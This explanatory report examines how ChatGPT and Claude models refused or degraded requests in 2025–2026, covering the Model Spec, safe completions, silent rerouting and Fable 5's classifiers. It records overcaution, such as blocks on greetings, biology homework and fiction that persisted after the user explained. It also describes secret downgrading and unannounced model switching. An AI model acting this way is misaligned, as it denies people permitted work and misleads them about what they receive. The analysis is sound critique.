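A model can also refuse a prompt for reasons unrelated to the side the prompt takes. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of matching prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B each fully refused a little over a fifth of the prompts, but GPT-OSS refused only one prompt in a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18% for Qwen. The paper suggests that a model may reject one version of a hypothetical because it sounds less plausible than the other, but leaves a direct test to later work. A high refusal rate is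 therefore not by itself a sign of bias, and even a one-sided refusal may have another explanation.

Models pick up associations that nobody chose, so uneven refusals need not be deliberate. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI decided to refuse Chargers fans more often, but the gap between them and Eagles fans on left-leaning requests was larger than the gap between conservative and liberal requests overall.

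Sudden changes in refusal rates look more deliberate. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the ten abortion articles to refusing two, just as Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. Because this sample was small, Dai and colleagues sent the main abortion article another 100 times to GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also jumped. It explicitly refused 88 times, but never refused a control article about skilled workers.

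The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation for the abortion refusals, but they don't show that OpenAI was reacting to Texas. OpenAI announced no change of policy, and refusals about Israel rose in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5, which would be strange if the company had adopted a new rule. Dai and colleagues admit they can only speculate about the cause.

The same audit found that, among American political figures, GPT-4.1 refused text about Joe Biden most often, ahead of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This counts against the view that OpenAI's models simply protect the left. For many of GPT-4.1's refusals, including one of an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, the stated reason was the length of the text, but the audit recorded more than 380 cases in which the model had repeated a longer article.

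Political pressure has also pushed companies to refuse less. OpenAI changed its policies in February 2025 to give more weight to "intellectual freedom", soon after a new American administration took office. In July the administration announced that the federal government would buy only "ideologically neutral" models. Some of the fall in refusals between 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been political, like the refusals themselves.

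Outsiders can measure whether refusals favor one side, but to prove intent they would need the instructions that companies give to the people who rate answers during training. None of the eight companies in the 2025 study disclosed its training data in any detail, let alone those instructions. Companies could settle much of the argument more easily by publishing refusal rates for matched requests from both sides, repeated many times and with different kinds of user. A company that found a gap and left it in place would then be responsible for it, whatever the cause.

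## ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026: fiction, rerouted conversations and adult content

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how ChatGPT should behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions come first. In February 2025 the company rewrote the Spec to favour what it calls intellectual freedom. That August it released a model trained to give partial answers in place of many refusals. In September users discovered that ChatGPT was moving their emotional conversations to a different model. OpenAI promised erotica for adults in October, but shelved the plan in March 2026.

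### The written rules

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, was fairly strict. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the spec's rule against anything "Not Safe For Work", which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI's ideal response to a user asking for tips on getting away with shoplifting was "I can't help with that", with no explanation or alternative.

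OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February rewrite, defines intellectual freedom as letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". It holds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The model still may not give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes another line, "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", which concedes much of the complaint about chatbots that will argue only one side of a dispute.

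The new rule on sexual content was harder to interpret. It banned erotica and extreme gore except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. In the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user thought this sentence might permit erotica, while another thought it clearly did not. Both readings are defensible, since nearly all erotica is creative and could fall under the exception.

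OpenAI (2025) had changed "creative" to "artistic" by the October version, which also includes a worked example. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that it can't be sexually explicit, then writes a tense scene without graphic detail. An explicit scene counts as a violation. Asking for a story is therefore not enough to qualify for the artistic exception, but novelists still have to guess what would qualify.

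Other parts of the October version allow writers more. ChatGPT may translate, summarise or correct the grammar of text that a user supplies, even if it would not write that text itself, because the user already has it. It may also insult people on request, though hateful content about protected groups is still banned. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the Spec treats refusing as the wrong response. Many of the comedians in the 2023 workshops would have welcomed that.

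Users can override the ban on gratuitous abuse because it is a default, but neither users nor developers can override the ban on erotica, which is a hard rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company keeps hard rules few because they can limit intellectual freedom, and that they mostly prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. An explicit scene between two adults on a train doesn't obviously belong on that list. The better argument for a hard rule is that some of the people asking are children, and OpenAI can't reliably tell which.

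OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the document up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, and training sometimes produces behavior it didn't intend. Some refusals are therefore errors by OpenAI's own standard, and users can cite the published rules to argue that a particular refusal is one of them. The forum thread *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* makes this complaint about refusals involving art.

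The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one.

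A new subsection that could matter to novelists explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a user wants. If a model's memory includes a user's half-finished thriller, the model has good reason to treat a question about poison as research. But memory could also worsen the problem in the previous section, where refusals depended on who the user seemed to be.

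### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the request. In GPT-5, released in August 2025, it replaced this with a method that evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method.

Their main example is a request for the electrical details of a circuit that ignites a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Fireworks crews need this information, and so might someone building a bomb. o3, a model trained the old way, responded differently to two prompts that asked for the same facts. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but replied only that it couldn't help when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

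GPT-5 declined to give the numbers when it received the first wording. It referred the user to fire safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols in place of values. A licensed pyrotechnician would find this more useful than o3's flat refusal but much less useful than o3's full answer, so the new method is worse for honest people who happened to phrase the request neutrally.

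Training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the risky details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Then it practises. It writes answers, and other models score each one for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A severe violation of the policy has a safety score of 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. A good refusal can still score well on helpfulness if it offers something useful. With some invented scores, the choices for the fireworks request might look like this:

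| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance, no numbers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model learns to give the third reply. Because the scores are multiplied, safety also isn't an absolute limit. A complete answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.7 would get 0.7 overall and beat the general guidance.

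OpenAI changed the policy behind the safety score at the same time. The old policy required models to refuse anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. ChatGPT can now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, which is very different from the shoplifting reply of 2024 and probably enough for a crime novelist. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

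#### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training. The other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless, taken from real ChatGPT use. They didn't know which model wrote which answer and didn't see OpenAI's policy.

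| Human reviewers' judgments | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence about the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with about the same safety. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

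In a larger test on about 9,000 prompts, graded by software, the controlled pair's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. On that scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete, relevant alternatives scores up to 3, so much of the gain came from better refusals to people whom the model was right to refuse. Those better refusals are useful, but they do little to reduce false positives.

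The method also suits fiction poorly. The test prompts fell into four categories (wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and sensitive information), so the results don't show how well it works for stories. An answer about fireworks may still be useful without the numbers, but taking the murder out of a murder scene changes the scene itself. The train story at least makes clear what was left out, unlike many of the television scripts in the 2023 audit. A later section describes experiments on how people react to such partial compliance.

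Some researchers prefer to improve refusals rather than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers the model toward explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives.

### An archive of mistakes

The *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, collects refusals that users consider mistaken. In one, a user uploaded a famous religious painting and asked who the figure was. ChatGPT declined, saying it didn't identify "real people in images, including religious or historical figures". A rule against identifying people protects the privacy of strangers in photographs, which isn't a concern for a saint in an old painting.

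In another entry, a user wanted to continue a cheerful piece of writing about smuggling serotonin past "sadness checkpoints" and setting off 3.7 kilojoules of "friendship energy". ChatGPT refused, treating this as a dangerous and illegal act. The words "smuggling" and "setting off" probably caused the error, rather than the amount of energy, which is slightly less than one food calorie.

A third case comes from a developer debugging their own web application. ChatGPT repeatedly refused to generate a login token for it, and the developer lost several hours building a workaround. Claude Code, another company's tool, produced the token and added some security advice. The archive's organiser suggests that ChatGPT should have asked whether the token was for the user's own system. A user could have lied, but an honest developer could have answered in a few seconds.

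The archive collects complaints and doesn't show how common they are. Its organiser took the first two cases from Reddit, including a thread set up for complaints about GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the developer volunteered the third. The organiser summarises the friendship prompt instead of reproducing it in full, so others can't rerun it. Still, the painting and metaphor cases are hard to defend under any reading of the policy, so they are useful test cases even if both are rare.

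### Rerouted conversations

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, many users demanded continued access to the older GPT-4o, whose style they preferred. In late September, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some of the replies they received came from a different model.

lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, gives a timeline. On 2 September OpenAI had announced a system that would route conversations showing "acute distress" to a different model. On 27 September a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was sending messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

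Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. Switching was temporary and happened message by message, he said, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the original announcement. Few people would object to special treatment for an emergency such as acute distress, but sensitive and emotional topics include death, divorce, war and love, the subjects of most serious fiction.

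Paying subscribers were especially angry, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one asked for a way to opt out because they were paying for GPT-4o and couldn't keep a chat on it. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another user wrote that the phone app didn't show the switch and the desktop site showed only a tiny icon that named GPT-5 on hover. This user had screenshots of rerouted prompts that weren't emotional, and suspected OpenAI was switching models to save money.

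The screenshots could equally show false positives, and outsiders can't test either explanation. Many of the complaints about flatter prose are even weaker evidence, because the people making them knew or suspected that the model had changed when they judged its writing. But Turley's statement confirms the central claim that ChatGPT was replacing the model people had chosen.

For most users this was close to a silent alteration, because they would ask about a switch only if they already suspected one. There is some case for discretion, since a notice that ChatGPT has switched models because the user seems upset could embarrass a person in trouble and end the conversation. But OpenAI could have shown the model's name beside every reply without revealing the reason for a switch. The next section describes Claude's fallback, which Anthropic uses for hazardous technical subjects instead of emotional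 ones.

According to a news report reposted as *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the features.

### The promise of adult content

In mid-September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "treat our adult users like adults" and allow flirtatious talk on request. In October he said that ChatGPT would also allow erotica for verified adults, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Parameter reports that the plan covered only text, with explicit images, audio and video still forbidden, and that the launch was originally set for December 2025.

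OpenAI missed its December target for the launch and its next target, the first quarter of 2026. ChatGPT told one user who asked about the plan that it would never allow explicit content again. This was a guess, like Gemini's account of its own blocks, but it proved more accurate than Altman's promise.

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved ChatGPT's adult content feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the news to the Financial Times, and Android Authority reports that OpenAI confirmed it to the newspaper. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

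The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives more of the reasons. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age check also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would have classified about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults.

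OpenAI could lower that number by requiring stronger evidence of age, but then it would wrongly shut out more adults or have to ask them for identity documents. This is the same tradeoff as setting the classifier cutoff in the first section, except that here the system classifies users by age instead of classifying their requests.

Business reasons probably mattered too. TechSpot describes the decision as part of a move toward products for companies and away from "side quests", and OpenAI had dropped its video app, Sora, days before. Investors had also seen users of xAI's chatbot Grok produce undressed images of real people, some of them minors, which led to bans in some regions. OpenAI's text-only plan would have excluded such images, so the scandal is a poor argument against written stories about invented adults.

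The plan had made no visible progress by September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported that OpenAI still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied. Adults who had waited a year for the feature had reason to feel misled. But they were better off than Replika's subscribers in 2023, because OpenAI had never given them a companion and then changed it.

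### Minors, distress and lawsuits

OpenAI made these decisions while families were suing it over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. Mishandling a suicidal user was already a far worse mistake than frustrating a comedian, and the suits added legal risk. The company has other reasons to be careful with distressed users, whether or not it is legally at fault. It can't tell from a few lines of despair whether the speaker is the user or a character.

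The rules for teenagers grew stricter over the same period. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Jucan's *OpenAI anunță schimbări pentru ChatGPT, după valul de procese intentate în SUA* (2026) links the launch to the wave of American lawsuits. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI applies the teen version to every user under 18 it can detect, and the chatbot avoids romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings.

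These measures don't seem to have been enough. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The complaints about blocked metaphors and about unprotected children can both be accurate, just as Gemini failed in two ways in the user's test.

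Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This is a fair criticism of the features that imitate affection, since adults experience distress too. It is a much less persuasive argument for applying all the teen restrictions to adults, because these also tighten the limits on violence and graphic content. Adults who write thrillers would then work under rules that OpenAI designed for users as young as 13.

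## Claude Fable 5, 2026: safety classifiers that flagged ordinary questions

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that moved requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, much as OpenAI's router moved emotional conversations to a more cautious one. In the first days after launch, the classifiers also flagged a greeting, a résumé and the question "What is protein?"

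### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Similar complaints had begun with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users blamed a surge in false positives on an updated classifier that enforced Anthropic's usage policy. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, filed more than 30 reports of blocks on seemingly harmless content, including Russian-language prompts, computational structural biology and cybersecurity coursework. Some users whom Anthropic had approved for security work found that the API didn't recognise their exemption.

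Thirty reports in a month is not many for a popular tool, but most people who get blocked don't file a bug report. The subjects of the reports are more informative than their number, because biology and security were also where Fable 5's users had the most trouble two months later.

### A launch with most biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time.

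Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that approach, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and partly because its models had become much better at real science. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. This skill could help people design gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver genes, or dangerous viruses. For the time being, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

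Anthropic later said it had started with a broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everybody, including the many people who never ask about biology. The company knew biologists would be frustrated, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

This is a good argument for releasing the model with a crude filter instead of holding it back. Programmers got a better model sooner, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they had the week before. But the argument holds only if the classifier doesn't flag programmers' ordinary requests and the fallback runs smoothly, and at first neither was reliably true.

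### "Hello!"

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of "essentially every session" on one account. In one session, Famulare had typed only "hello!" The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collects this and other complaints from the launch. One user couldn't get help editing the résumé of an application security architect. Another asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for non-research laboratories. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, posted that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

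Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and being downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer.

The classifier worked roughly as Anthropic had designed it to when it flagged the question about protein, which is a biology topic. The block on "hello!" was an error, because nothing in Anthropic's stated policy covers greetings.

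The classifier most likely flagged something other than the greeting. Anthropic's checks cover all of the model's input, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Famulare blamed the fixed material that Claude Code sends ahead of the user's message, such as its system prompt and tool descriptions. This can't be the whole explanation, because other people who used Claude Code weren't flagged every time. Perhaps a disease modeller's set-up added some biological terms, but nobody has confirmed this.

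Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the classifiers "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the evening of 10 June, the company had conceded that its safeguards were too strict.

### A test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions that researchers often use to compare models. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, asking only for the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

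| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise. The differences between subjects are much more useful than the overall rate of 36%, which depends on how many biology subjects the tester chose. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the classifier blocked every high-school biology question and a smaller share of the virology questions, so it clearly isn't picking out the dangerous parts of biology.

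The zero for computer security doesn't prove that the cybersecurity classifier was accurate, because the exam questions were about concepts and the classifier may have been designed to detect working code and practical tasks. The zeros for mathematics and philosophy show that Claude Code's standard text didn't set off the classifier by itself, at least on the tester's computer that day.

In this test, the blocked questions didn't fall back to Opus 4.8, the step that was supposed to make false positives tolerable. Instead, Claude Code returned an error for an apparent violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The tester warned that one such error could halt a longer job shared by several AI agents.

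### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure may well be accurate, but it measures the share of sessions affected, to use the first section's term, rather than the false positive rate. It counts every session with a fallback, whether the classifier stopped an attacker, blocked a harmless question on purpose or made a mistake. The company did not immediately respond when a reporter asked for more detailed numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

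As with the security testers in the first section's example, the average also doesn't show who was affected. Famulare was flagged in nearly every session, while many other users never saw a fallback. Counting sessions also understates the trouble for people doing long jobs, because a session with ten fallbacks counts once.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, one of the firms that tested Fable 5 independently, scored the model once with Opus 4.8's fallback answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on the firm's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

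A refusal lowers the second score only if Opus 4.8 had answered that question correctly. The fall of almost 38 points therefore means that Fable 5 refused at least about 38% of the questions.

### Trouble for independent testers

The fallbacks made it hard for outside testers to know which model they were testing. Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which answers Opus 4.8 had written. This is a fairly weak form of the notice Anthropic had promised. Developers using the API got only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

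Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and sometimes switched models partway through one. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the fallback lowered the score. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%, so counting or excluding the fallback tasks could change a comparison between companies.

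The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of a different safeguard. Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and partly to find false positives, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

Publishing scores both with and without the classifiers, as Vals AI did, seems best because buyers can see how good the model is and how much of that performance they will get. The score without classifiers describes a model that the public can't use, and the score with them can become out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

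### The hidden safeguard

At launch, people were angriest about the safeguard described in the first section, which secretly weakened Fable 5's answers about building the most advanced language models. The safeguard covered subjects such as training a model across many computers and designing specialised chips.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The safeguard therefore protected the company's lead as well as the public, and outsiders could not tell which reason mattered more to Anthropic.

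The company expected the affected traffic, about 0.03% of the total, to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent only their proportionate share of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 / 0.1). Organisations that build AI probably send far more than their share, so the true figure was probably lower than 30%, but it was still much higher than 0.03%.

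#### What critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, accepted the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that they could be frustrating, but that Anthropic had every right to use them and was consistent in doing so. But Lambert objected to secretly downgrading some requests, arguing that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is itself misaligned, and asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade these requests openly.

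Other critics disliked the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried for people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" had greatly strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopoly.

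The objection to secrecy is the stronger one. A user who receives a refusal can try another tool, but one who unknowingly receives a deliberately worse answer may build on it or publish incorrect test results for the model. Once users know that this can happen, they also can't tell whether a disappointing answer about training software is an ordinary mistake or sabotage.

#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the release. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

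In the statement, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, because they learn something from each block about where the boundary lies. To keep a visible safeguard effective, the company has to block more of the requests near the boundary, which are often harmless. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so it can be narrower. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would therefore cause more false positives until its classifiers improved.

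The reasoning is plausible, and it means that users who demanded openness were also asking, perhaps without realising it, for more mistaken blocks. They were probably still better off. A visible false positive takes some of the user's time and leaves them with a weaker answer, but that answer is clearly labelled. Hidden false positives can do much more harm because the user doesn't know to check the answer or ask again. Users also couldn't check the company's claim that the hidden version had "very few false positives", since the people affected would not have known.

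Some replies to Anthropic's announcement were approving. One developer wrote that silent switches had made it impossible to benchmark their own work, and another wrote that they could now filter results by which model had answered. But a third complained that they would have asked Opus if they had wanted its answer, and now had to stop it, switch back and try again. Lambert credited the company with moving quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

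### A confusing summer

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 later in June and restored it at the start of July. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported at the time that a new classifier might cause false positives.

Many users thought the restored model had become less intelligent. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmark firm took a day to find that the model hadn't changed, but a classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. ChatGPT users had made similar guesses in 2025 about why its prose had become worse. When a company can change the model or the filter separately, people who notice worse answers can easily blame the wrong one.

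Other Claude models drew complaints that summer. In *I used to love Claude*, the technology writer Grush (2026) describes a story idea in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to work on it, even after Grush explained several times that it was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, the model complied.

Those refusals came from the model, not a separate classifier, so narrowing Fable 5's filters would not affect them. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened all its models to satisfy the American government but had no direct evidence. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 voters found Claude far too preachy and 39% reported no problems. The 36% is probably too high for users in general, because people who click on an article about Claude getting worse are not typical users.

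Grush also listed Opus 4.7 among the models that had caused the fewest problems, although its classifier had prompted the April complaints. A novelist and a structural biologist can form opposite views of how strict the same model is.

### The August revision

On 6 August Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier. The company describes requests as falling on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests just before dual-use, which are very likely harmless but which the classifier blocks anyway. At launch this margin covered almost all of biology.

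A margin like this is useful because people with harmful aims try to disguise their requests as ordinary research. Anthropic mentions live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from work on snake venom. The margin can be narrower as classifiers get better at telling such work from an attempt to make a weapon.

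Anthropic tried to make the classifier more accurate by rewriting its rules and retraining it, as described in the first section, then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content. Questions about lab results, symptoms and biology homework should now usually pass the classifier, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical work.

Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. If the new classifier still blocks nearly all the harmful and dual-use requests, most of the fallbacks that disappeared must have been for harmless ones, so by Anthropic's revised rules, roughly 85% or more of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. This is only an estimate, because the mix of requests in the tests may differ from real use, but it is close to the 95% in the first section's invented example.

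Constantin quotes an observer who joked after the revision that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic accepted that the narrower margin would still produce some false positives. It also said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because dual-use requests still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

### Access for verified professionals

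Anthropic's answer for those professionals is to check who they are. At launch it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend important software and networks, and planned to let a few biologists use a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals several Claude models with looser limits on biology. A separate Cyber Verification Program covers security work.

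Identity checks give the company context that a prompt alone lacks, and let it keep strict limits for the public without stopping vaccine research. The programmes accept individuals as well as organisations, but someone at a known laboratory will presumably find it easier to prove their purpose than a student or a self-taught security tester. Neither programme covers novelists, who may have questions about poison.

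Verification also works only if the software lets verified users through. The security workers who complained about Opus 4.7 in April already had Anthropic's approval, but the classifier still blocked them.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and advertised fewer interruptions among its improvements. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity per session for some users. The cybersecurity reduction was new, but the 85% figure is probably August's reduction announced again, since Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

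Anthropic had a commercial reason to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business benefits when customers use several models, but the complaint fits what other developers had been posting since June.

Fable 5.1's release also included an unusually clean measurement of how much the remaining errors reduced the model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference between their scores on ordinary work should come mainly from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo reports Anthropic's explanation that tasks unrelated to hacking had triggered the cybersecurity safeguards. For a programmer, the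 score difference is more useful than a count of blocks because it measures how much work went undone.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Ordinary biology questions now cause much less trouble than they did in June. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) describes asking the model for an impressive demonstration. From a single prompt, it made a web page that writes a sentence as DNA and simulates sequencing it. No safeguard interrupted the work, but Turner expected that anyone doing "real bio work" would probably run into one.

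Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers all three versions of Fable, still describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. When a flagged request switches a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user switches back. It may switch to Opus again if the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

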